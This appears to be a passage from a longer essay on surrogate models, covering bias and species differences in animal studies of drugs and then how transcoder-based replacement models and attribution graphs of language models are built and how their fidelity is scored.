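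Bias can distort results even when groups are large. If a researcher chooses which animals to treat, the healthier ones may end up in the treated group. Randomisation prevents this. If the researcher measuring the outcome knows which animals received the drug, hope can influence borderline judgements, so the researcher should be blinded. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* describes an analysis of 290 conference abstracts on animal or cell experiments, of which only 94 reported randomisation and 31 reported blinding. The odds of a significant result were 3.4 times as high without randomisation and 3.2 times as high without blinding. Researchers who skip these precautions may differ in other ways too, so these ratios don't isolate the effect of either precaution.

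These weaknesses are still common. Entwistle and colleagues found adequate randomisation in only 18% of the animal studies they examined and properly blinded assessment of outcomes in 34%. Most of the other papers did not give enough detail to tell. They also cite a Danish survey in which the share of animal studies reporting randomisation rose from 24% in 2009 to only 41% in 2018.

### Missing studies

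Even sound experiments can mislead if researchers publish only the successful ones. *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement* (Sena, van der Worp and colleagues, 2010) covers 1,359 experiments that tested 16 stroke treatments in almost 20,000 animals. Only ten publications, about 2%, reported no significant effect on the volume of damaged brain tissue.

To estimate how many experiments were missing, they plotted each result against its precision. Imprecise experiments should scatter widely on both sides of the average and precise ones should cluster near it, so the plot should look like a funnel. A gap on the unfavourable side suggests that researchers left disappointing results unpublished. A method called trim-and-fill removes the unmatched results on the favourable side, estimates the centre of what remains, then restores the removed results and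 adds a mirror image of each on the other side.

By this estimate, 214 experiments were missing. Adding them lowered the average reduction in damage from 31.3% to 23.8%, so the published literature overstated the benefit by nearly a third. For oestrogens, the figure fell further, from 26.7% to 11.9%. These estimates are rough, because factors other than missing studies can make a funnel plot lopsided, and the method often misses bias when there are few studies. It made no correction for NXY-059, a drug that later failed in patients, although a separate review had found four unpublished experiments on it, two of which showed no clear effect.

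Publication bias can't fully explain why the stroke drugs failed, since an average benefit of almost 24% remains after correcting for it. The size of the benefit in animals also poorly predicted which drugs would succeed. NXY-059 reduced damage by 43.8%, while tissue plasminogen activator (tPA), the clot-dissolving drug that doctors do use for stroke, reduced it by only 22.5%, the third-smallest effect of the 16. Correcting for missing studies makes tPA's effect even smaller.

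### Young animals and early treatment

Another stroke drug, tirilazad, reduced brain damage by about 32% in the animal experiments that Sena and colleagues collected. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga report that it worked in animals treated within ten minutes of the stroke. Patients can rarely reach a hospital that quickly, and the clinical trials, in which patients received the drug within five hours, failed.

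Stroke researchers have also used mostly young, healthy animals, although most patients are elderly and many have high blood pressure. Many experimental stroke treatments work less well in patients with high blood pressure. A perfectly randomised and blinded study can therefore be right about young rats and still mislead doctors about their patients. Biomedical researchers say such a study has internal validity but lacks external validity.

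The same mismatch in timing occurs in other diseases. Ineichen and colleagues describe a review of cardiac arrest treatments that found animals received drugs about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, compared with 19.4 minutes for people. Researchers studying multiple sclerosis often treat animals days before symptoms appear. The drug may then work by preventing the disease, which doesn't help patients whom doctors can identify only once they are ill.

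The animal model isn't always to blame for these failures. If a drug works in animals only when given within the first few minutes, a trial that gives it hours later doesn't test that finding. *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* lists this mismatch among the causes of failed translation, along with trials too small to detect a real benefit. Tirilazad's trials differed from the animal studies in several ways at once, so their failure doesn't show whether the drug would help an elderly patient treated within ten minutes.

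### Differences between species

In other cases, better timing and older animals would make little difference. TGN1412 was an antibody designed to act on the immune system, and its developers tested it in monkeys because monkeys are closely related to people. In 2006, six volunteers received a dose 500 times smaller than the one that had been safe in animals. Within minutes, all six began to have a severe inflammatory reaction that led to multiple organ failure.

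Randomising or blinding the monkey study would not have revealed the danger if monkeys did not react as people do. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga use the case to argue that even small biological differences can matter greatly in a complex organism. A difference in one receptor or enzyme can make a pathway that looks identical in two species behave differently in each.

Mice tolerate far more of the bacterial toxin used in the inflammation study than people do. Seok and colleagues report that the lethal dose for most strains of mice is 5 to 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while a dose hundreds of thousands of times smaller, 30 billionths of a gram per kilogram, has caused shock in a person. This resilience may partly explain why the mice's genes responded so differently. Seok and colleagues suggest that more severe injuries might produce a closer match, but mice with larger burns would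 need intensive care to survive, and no such mouse model existed.

Species differences can also hide side effects. Natalizumab worked against multiple sclerosis in both animals and people, but in some patients it led to a serious illness caused by a virus that rodents don't carry. The drug would still count as a success under measures that only compare whether a treatment works in animals and in people.

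### Whether better design would help

Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga accept that researchers can reduce bias, use older and sicker animals, and give treatments at realistic times. They argue that these changes will never make animal studies reliable, because the species differences would remain. The ancestors of mice and people separated about 85 million years ago, and the two species have since adapted to different diets, microbes and ways of life. Researchers could look for the diseases in which these differences don't matter, but they would then face the extrapolator's circle again. The philosopher Daniel Steel believes researchers can sometimes escape it.

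Their evidence includes a failed attempt to reform animal studies of stroke. In 1999, a group from universities and industry issued standards for these studies, but by 2012 the success rate had not improved. Researchers have tested more than a thousand stroke drugs in animals, and only one has entered clinical use. The lack of improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers may not have followed the standards. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga acknowledge that poor internal validity may still be part of the problem.

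Other researchers think they can do much more to improve external validity. *External validity in translational biomedicine* recommends using aged animals, animals with several illnesses, and "wildlings", which are laboratory mice with the microbes of wild mice and immune responses closer to those of people. It also recommends repeating experiments in several laboratories under deliberately varied conditions, so that a result can't depend on one laboratory's diet or cages. Stroke researchers mostly agree. The opinion papers examined in *Are researchers moving away from animal models as a result of poor* most often attributed failure to poor external validity (59 mentions), poor internal validity (48) and problems with the clinical trials (40), and few challenged the use of animals itself.

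The most recent argument is about what happens when animal studies improve. Sueur's 2026 review classified 86 works that cite the 5% figure. Ten defended animal experiments, all with conditions, and twelve criticised them. Several studies had found that more rigorous animal experiments, or experiments repeated across laboratories, show smaller benefits. Sueur takes these smaller benefits as evidence that poor design is not the main problem, because better studies should translate better.

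But we would also expect smaller effects if poor design were the problem. Bias makes useless drugs look effective, so removing it should lower the average benefit and stop more drugs before they reach patients. The drugs that still pass should succeed in people more often than drugs do now if design is mainly to blame, but fail about as often as before if species differences are. The size of the effect in animals can't settle this, so researchers would have to follow enough rigorously tested drugs into human trials to compare success rates. Ineichen and colleagues cite some evidence that drugs that work across varied laboratory conditions do better in people, but no one has yet made the large comparison.

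Species differences also matter more for some diseases than for others. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga allow that animal models have had some success with diseases caused by a single gene. Tofersen fits this pattern because the rodents and patients shared a mutant SOD1 gene. Better studies can be worthwhile even where a large species difference remains, although Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga dismiss an improvement that would help only "to some extent". Scannell and Bosley's model suggests that even a small gain in predictive validity can be valuable.

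Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga would rather fund methods based on human biology, such as organoids (small three-dimensional cultures of human cells) and chips that imitate organs. Sueur argues that these methods are already better than animals for some purposes, but grants that they only imperfectly reproduce illnesses involving several organs. They avoid the difference between species but introduce other differences, because a cluster of cells has no circulation, immune system or medical history unless someone builds in a substitute. Using human material also does not guarantee better prediction. Ineichen and colleagues suggest comparing animal research with fields that use few animals, such as medical devices, where the share of ideas that reach patients might be just as low.

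## How a replacement model is built

Researchers build a replacement model by swapping the target model's MLP layers for transcoders and leaving the rest unchanged. They therefore know which parts of the surrogate are copies of the target and which are imitations, whereas many of the differences between a mouse and a patient are unknown.

### The transcoder

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders, which others had proposed but not studied in depth. Researchers already got features from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a vector from inside a model using a few features. These autoencoders help show what a vector represents, but not how an MLP layer computed it.

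Suppose a feature for Polish surnames is active before an MLP layer, and another feature is active after it. The first affects the second through many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so the effect depends on the rest of the input. An experiment on one sentence might show that the Polish feature mattered there, but not whether it matters in other sentences or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

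A transcoder imitates the computation itself. It receives the vector x that enters the MLP layer and tries to produce the layer's output, y:

z = ReLU(E x + b₁)

ŷ = D z + b₂

E is a table of numbers in which each row is one feature's encoder vector. The transcoder takes the dot product of each encoder vector with x, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It then adds a constant from b₁, and ReLU sets any negative result to zero. The list z holds the resulting activations, which measure how strongly each feature responds to x. Each column of D is one feature's decoder vector. The transcoder multiplies each decoder vector by its feature's activation, then adds the scaled vectors and the constant vector b₂ to get its imitation ŷ.

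An ordinary MLP layer has much the same form. A transcoder is wider, often with 32 or more features for every number in x, and nearly all of its features are at zero on any given token. Training adjusts E, D and the constants to minimise a loss:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the sum of the squared differences between the real output and the imitation. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the activations multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the imitation less accurate.

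Each feature writes a fixed vector, so its direct effect on a feature in a later layer is easy to calculate. At the same token position, feature i contributes this much to feature j:

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, and eⱼ is the encoder vector of feature j. Only the activation zᵢ depends on the prompt. The dot product of dᵢ and eⱼ is fixed after training, so it describes the connection on every input. The experiment with Polish surnames could not do this.

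Transcoders would be of little use if their features were harder to interpret than an autoencoder's. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two kinds of feature on a model with 410 million parameters, examining 50 of each without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's.

### Features that write to several layers

Language models often seem to do the same thing in many layers. In several model families, the vectors in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so a model may have to keep amplifying a piece of information to stop newer information from drowning it out. If every layer has its own transcoder, called a per-layer transcoder (PLT), each of these steps needs its own feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the answer is Denmark, PLTs produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

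Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to shorten such chains. A feature in a CLT reads from the residual stream at one layer but helps to imitate the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

In these formulas, xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, Eₗ holds the encoder vectors of that layer's features, and aₗ holds their activations. D₁→ₗ holds the decoder vectors that features at layer 1 use to write to layer l, and so on for later layers. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training sets a separate threshold for each feature.

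The loss again combines reconstruction and sparsity, now added up over all layers:

loss = Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Dₗ,ᵢ‖ · aₗ,ᵢ)

The second sum covers every feature i at every layer l. Dₗ,ᵢ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and ‖Dₗ,ᵢ‖ is the length of the resulting vector. Multiplying this length by the activation gives the size of the feature's total output. The function tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1, at a rate that depends on the constant c. Once a feature is clearly active, making it stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty therefore roughly counts active features, whereas Dunefsky and colleagues' penalty keeps growing with the activation.

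The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 features active on each token. The largest CLT for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token.

With a CLT, the seven Copenhagen steps collapse into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model amplifies Copenhagen step by step, the CLT computes the same result in a different way. The loss allows this because it rewards the CLT for matching the output of every MLP layer, but not for computing those outputs as the model does. Matching every layer is still a stricter test than matching only the model's final answer.

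### From the replacement model to a copy for one prompt

To build the replacement model, the researchers run the original model but discard each MLP layer's output and add the CLT's approximation of it to the residual stream instead. Attention works as before, but on slightly different vectors.

These differences build up because an error at the second layer changes the input to the third layer's features, and so on through the later layers. The CLT was also trained only on vectors from the original model, so it is less reliable on the altered vectors in the replacement model.

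To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact copy, the local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and record what happens inside it. At every layer and token position, they subtract the CLT's imitation from the real MLP output to get an error term:

εₗ = yₗ − ŷₗ

Researchers then add each error term back as a constant. They also freeze the attention pattern and the normalisation denominators at their recorded values. The attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much information each position receives from each earlier one. The normalisation denominators are the numbers by which the model divides its vectors to control their size.

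On this prompt, the local replacement model now has exactly the same internal vectors and outputs as the original. This doesn't show that the CLT is accurate, because the error terms would produce the same match even if the CLT's weights were random. A CLT should be judged by how much of the original's computation its features reproduce and how much the error terms supply.

### How the edges are calculated

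Freezing these parts makes the direct interactions between features linear, so doubling one feature's activation doubles its direct effect on another, and the effects of several features add up. The three main sources of nonlinearity in a transformer are the neurons in the MLP layers, the attention pattern and normalisation. The CLT bypasses the MLP neurons. The attention pattern depends on the vectors at both positions in a complicated way, but once it is fixed, an attention head multiplies the vector at one position by fixed numbers and adds the result at another. Normalisation with frozen denominators is division by a constant. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold.

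The researchers can therefore draw the computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has this weight:

Aₛ→ₜ = aₛ × wₛ→ₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of the source feature, and wₛ→ₜ is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt:

wₛ→ₜ = Σₗ (Dₛ→ₗ)ᵀ Jₗ→ₜ eₜ

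The sum runs over the layers the source writes to before the target reads. Dₛ→ₗ is the vector the source writes at layer l, eₜ is the target's encoder vector, and ᵀ indicates that the product is a single number, as in a dot product. The matrix J describes how a change to the residual stream at the source's position affects the stream at the target's. It adds up every route between them, either directly up the residual stream or through one or more attention heads, and scales each attention step by the frozen attention weight. If the two features are at the same position and no attention is involved, J has no effect apart from normalisation, and each term is the same kind of dot product that Dunefsky and colleagues used.

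The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) calculates the weights of all of a target's incoming edges at once, without listing the routes. It runs a single backward pass from each target, using the same procedure that calculates gradients in training.

The incoming edges add up to the target's value before its threshold is applied. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives 3 from one feature, 1.5 from another, −2 from a third and 0.5 from an error node. Its total is 3, so it is active. Without the first input, the total would be 0 and the feature would be inactive. The graph accounts for the full total of every active feature in this way, but the contributions from error nodes are unexplained.

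### How the model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on the 18-layer model with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the acronym. The model outputs "DAG" as a single token, so it has to combine the initials of three words in one step.

The graph has three main paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features specific to it. Three of these features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, and all three connect to the same later features. The researchers therefore group them into one unit, called a supernode.

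Attention heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses the next token. There, the "Digital" features activate features that promote tokens starting with D, the "Analytics" features activate ones that promote A as the second letter, and the "Group" features do the same for a final G. Some later features combine the first two letters and promote tokens that start with DA. Others directly raise the score of DAG as a whole. The features that promote A, DA and DAG are all in layer 13 or later. Each word also has a direct edge to the output, through attention alone.

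Two more groups of features, which respond to being inside an acronym and to the N that has already appeared, also raise the score of "DAG". They may help explain why the model writes the acronym without its first letter. "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where attention goes, which the graph can't show.

They tested these paths in the original model by reversing the sign of each group's activations, with attention still frozen. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the DA features, as the graph predicted.

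### Pruning

The diagram described above is a small part of the full graph. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

They first ignore the sign of each edge and rescale the edges so that those entering any node add up to 1. Call the resulting table of weights M. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and the total influence of one node on another is the sum over all the paths between them:

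B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

M covers paths of one step, M² covers paths of two, and so on. I is the identity matrix, which leaves what it multiplies unchanged. The researchers rank nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of that influence. They then rank the remaining edges in a similar way and keep enough to account for 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

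The researchers chose the cutoffs by hand as a compromise. For another acronym prompt, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes, while the standard 80% left 55 and 70% left 27. The nodes discarded at the standard cutoff are individually weak, but together they account for about a fifth of the influence. The ranking also ignores signs, so a node that strongly supports the answer ranks the same as one that opposes it just as strongly.

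A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers therefore label features and group them into supernodes by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried could make all the groupings they needed. Their published diagrams are smaller still and often omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that mark an addition problem as mathematics. A diagram with six boxes is a researcher's summary of a pruned graph of a surrogate, simplified at each stage.

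### What the graph leaves out

The graph shows what information attention moves, but not why attention moves it from one position rather than another. For example, when a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", small models complete it with "Sally" by looking for an earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku leaves out this search, which is the interesting part, and shows only that "Sally" earlier in the prompt leads to "Sally" in the output.

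Researchers freeze attention patterns and leave them unexplained because each pattern depends on pairs of features, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that supplies it. Explaining a pattern would mean considering every such pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Some newer tools attempt to trace attention patterns too, including one from the OpenMOSS group that is now on Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring features and graphs.

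The second omission is the cause of each error node. Error nodes have edges leading out but none leading in, because the researchers calculate them by subtraction and then treat them as constants. An error node may stand for a concept the CLT never learned or for many small inaccuracies, and the graph can't show which. Anyone tracing an answer backwards has to stop at an error node. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

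The graph also leaves out inactive features, even though an answer may depend on one feature having suppressed another. Researchers can add an inactive feature if they already suspect it matters, or compare two similar prompts to find features active in only one.

Each graph covers only one prompt. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their collaborators compare these graphs to execution traces, which record what a computer program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To find the general method, researchers have to compare many graphs or study the fixed connections between features.

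### Cost and open tools

Training the transcoders takes the most compute. A CLT feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so if the number of features per layer stays the same, the total size grows with the square of the number of layers. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and roughly a billion parameters. They used 65,536 features per layer. Each feature has one encoder vector and an average of about 8.5 decoder vectors, each 2,048 numbers long, so the CLT has around 20 billion parameters, many times more than the whole target model.

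The training took 17 hours on eight H100 data-centre GPUs. It also needed the target's internal vectors for 300 million tokens, which would have filled about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues compressed them to about 4 terabytes, which lost some accuracy. For larger models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a replacement with 2 million features takes about 210 H100-hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and that training one with 5 million features takes 3,844 H100-hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

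PLTs are easier to train, but Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs do at least as well for the same amount of compute, and the joint project found CLTs generally, though not dramatically, better. Another option is the skip transcoder, which adds a simple linear map from the layer's input to its output, so that the features account only for the rest. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found that on an acronym prompt, skip transcoders needed fewer features to account for the same share of the influence. But in the joint project's tests on GPT-2, skip transcoders imitated the MLP layers more accurately, yet the resulting graphs usually explained less, perhaps because the linear map also passes on errors from earlier layers.

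Once someone has trained the transcoders, making a graph takes little computing power. Hanna and colleagues designed *circuit-tracer* to find, display and test graphs, and it can run the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on a free online GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory. Neuronpedia lets people make graphs without writing code. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has released a separate library, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text.

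Hanna and colleagues used their library to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2. They again found features for Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". When they suppressed these and strengthened the features for California, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

The table shows the main public transcoders, based on the models listed on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page in May 2026 and on the contents of Gemma Scope 2. B and M stand for billions and millions of parameters.

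| Model family | Developer | Sizes with PLTs | Sizes with CLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Google | 2B | 2B |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 270M, 1B |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | 1B | 1B |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | None listed |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | None listed | 20B |

All of these are open models, and the largest has 27 billion parameters. Outsiders who want to use these tools to learn about Claude therefore have to use an open model as a surrogate for Claude, and a replacement model as a surrogate for the open model.

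## What the fidelity scores of a replacement model measure

Even people with full access to a target need to know how closely its replacement model matches it. They can compare the two models' predictions, layer outputs, or responses to a disturbance, or calculate how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes. These measures often give different results, so a replacement model with "80% fidelity" might be a close match or a poor one, depending on the measure and the prompts.

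### Reproducing the output of each layer

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how well a transcoder imitates its MLP layer:

FVU = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

Here y is the layer's real output on one token, ŷ is the imitation, and ȳ is the average real output. Both sums run over many tokens. A perfect transcoder has an FVU of 0, and one that always produces the average output has an FVU of 1. The score exceeds 1 if the imitation is worse than the average. Ameisen and colleagues report a similar measure, normalised error, which is about 11.5% for their largest CLT trained on the 18-layer research model and 21.7% for their largest trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

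A low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) shows that the transcoder reproduces most of the layer's output when given vectors from the original model. The score does not measure how well the transcoder does on the altered vectors it receives in a replacement model.

FVU also weights each part of the output by its variance, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose a layer's output varies in two independent directions, with a variance of 99 in one and 1 in the other, and the model's next word depends only on the smaller one. A transcoder that reproduces only the larger direction has an FVU of 0.01 but omits the information needed to predict the next word, while one that reproduces only the smaller direction has an FVU of 0.99 even though it preserves that information.

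### Reproducing the prediction

To test the replacement model as a whole, researchers run it without error terms and compare its predictions with the original's. Top-1 agreement is the share of prompts on which both models give the highest probability to the same token. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares all the probabilities:

KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability in the original model and q is its probability in the replacement model. KL is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and rises steeply when the replacement model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely in the original.

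The two scores can rank surrogates differently. In this invented example, the model has three possible answers to the Dallas prompt:

| | Austin | Dallas | Houston | Same top token? | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Surrogate A | 40% | 50% | 10% | No | 0.09 |
| Surrogate B | 34% | 33% | 33% | Yes | 0.19 |

Surrogate B gives the right top token by a small margin, but its other probabilities are further from the original's. Surrogate A is closer to the original overall, but its top token is wrong.

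Top-1 agreement also depends heavily on how easy the prompts are. If the original model gives one token a 99% probability, even a crude imitation will usually predict the same token. Ameisen and colleagues report 50% agreement for the 18-layer model, but they deliberately used a harder test. They took short passages from a public dataset and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Since the original model was right on all the test prompts, the replacement model was wrong on half of them. It would probably agree more often on ordinary text, which contains many predictable tokens.

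### How much of a graph the features account for

A local replacement model's top-1 agreement with the original model is always 100%, apart from rounding errors, because the error terms guarantee the match however bad the transcoders are. If the transcoders always output zero, the model would still answer "Austin", but its graph would contain only prompt tokens, error nodes and the output, with no features. Error terms also guarantee a match in the local replacement models for image generators in *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026).

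A better question is therefore how much the error terms contribute. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, which a small graph can illustrate. Suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node.

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt without ending at an error node. Only one path in this graph reaches the prompt:

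replacement score = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The other 0.6 comes from error nodes, 0.2 directly and 0.4 through the feature.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node that receives input, it takes the share that comes from features or the prompt, then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. The output has a share of 0.8 and a weight of 1, while the feature has a share of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8:

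completeness score = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.67

Completeness is higher because it counts the whole link from the feature to the output as explained, even though half of what activated the feature is unexplained.

The gap between the completeness and replacement scores grows with the length of the path. If every node receives 80% of its input from features or the prompt, completeness is 0.8 however many steps there are, but the replacement score falls to 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four, because it is multiplied by 0.8 at each step.

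This helps explain the difference in scores between CLTs and PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a representative prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The CLT's graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the PLTs' graph has 0.78 and 0.37. The two kinds of transcoder therefore account for about the same share of each step. On another prompt, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs, and that difference would be enough to produce most of the gap in replacement scores. A CLT would also score higher if it skipped steps that the original model takes, so its higher score doesn't show that it is closer to the original's mechanism.

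Neither score depends on whether anyone can interpret the features. A feature counts in full even if it responds to several unrelated things or researchers have labelled it wrongly. Like the pruning method, the scores do not account for the signs of the edges.

Pruning lowers the scores because the discarded nodes count as errors. At the standard cutoff, the graph for the acronym prompt shrank from 236 nodes to 55, and its completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.70. With 27 nodes, completeness was 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues don't score the simplified diagrams they publish.

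### Responding to the same disturbance

None of these scores measures how the original model would behave if one of its internal steps changed. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, made the corresponding change in the original model, and measured how later features responded. The Spearman correlation between these effects and the influence predicted by the graphs was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

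The graphs therefore ranked the effects fairly well. But a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are right, and the team ignored the signs of the effects. Some of the agreement was also almost guaranteed, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another depends on the same fixed connection that the researchers used to draw the edge.

Knock-on effects are the harder test. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, and B activating C. Suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, but C will weaken only if the effect spreads from B to C in the original model. The 0.72 figure combines direct and knock-on effects, so it probably overstates how well the graphs predict knock-on effects.

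The team also compared how the whole local replacement model and the original model respond to the same disturbance at one token position, such as a change to an earlier feature or an added random vector. They subtracted each model's undisturbed vectors from its disturbed ones to get the change. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. In a more detailed breakdown for the largest CLT, the similarity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the type of disturbance.

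The errors compounded over later layers. The changes in the two models gradually diverged in direction and sometimes differed greatly in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. The original model rescales its vectors after a disturbance, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the values from before the disturbance.

Larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error and higher graph scores, but on this test the directions of their responses were slightly less accurate and the sizes were much less accurate. Someone choosing a CLT by its FVU or replacement score could therefore get one that predicts interventions worse.

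The interventions in the team's case studies tested coarser predictions, so their many successes don't necessarily contradict these results. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, checked whether the effect went in the expected direction, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. A graph can pass that test and still be wrong about how strongly one feature affects another ten layers later. Both kinds of test also froze attention in the original model, so neither could detect a disturbance that would have changed where attention goes.

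### Better reconstruction without better predictions

The invented layer with two directions shows that FVU and KL can diverge in principle. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found this divergence in practice. To find out what transcoders add to a model's existing neurons, they built a rival surrogate from those neurons. For each token, they kept the most active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. Each layer of Gemma 3 4B, one of their main test models, has 10,240 neurons.

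This surrogate was poor at first, with an FVU above 1 on Gemma 3 4B. The researchers then added a small linear map at each layer to correct the combined output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but the FVU was still much higher than theirs. Adding more terms to the correction lowered the FVU without improving the KL divergence. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

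The transcoders therefore reproduced the layers more accurately, but the replacement models built from them made less accurate predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reproduce has little effect on the model's behaviour.

The comparison favours the neurons because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce KL, the score on which the neurons did better, and gave the transcoders no matching correction. The experiment is good evidence that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better predictions. It is weaker evidence that neurons are the better starting point, because a transcoder with the same extra training might have scored better.

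Despite its name, the replacement score, like FVU, can be calculated without running the replacement model on its own. It depends on how large the reconstruction errors are and how they spread through the graph. Graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Google's Gemma Scope 2 transcoders when both used a typical number of active units.

### Features that copy neurons

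Transcoders and neurons also overlap. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both point in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron. The usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7. They examined 13 public transcoders and found that neuron features are a minority but are active far more often than the rest. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, neuron features made up 5.9% of the features and 57.9% of the activations. At the same depth in Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%.

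To see which features matter for fidelity, the researchers compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the real layer's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave only about 0.05.

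A transcoder with a few dozen active features can't reproduce the whole Jacobian, so even the best possible score is below 1. But in late layers the same number of real neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders, so the transcoders fell short of the best possible score there. The score of 0.3 is also not comparable with the 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues found one layer after a disturbance. The Jacobian test isolates a single MLP layer, whereas the two models in the disturbance test share their attention layers and residual stream, which makes their responses more alike.

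The low score for the other features suggests that they help reproduce a layer's outputs without reproducing how the layer responds to change. The score doesn't show that these features are useless. Transcoders were much better than neurons at finding common word pairs, such as "social security". For 76% of the pairs tested on Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the pair, compared with 0% for the chosen neurons. In another case, three neurons that each respond to several things were active on the Russian word for "red", and a transcoder combined them into features that respond only to "red".

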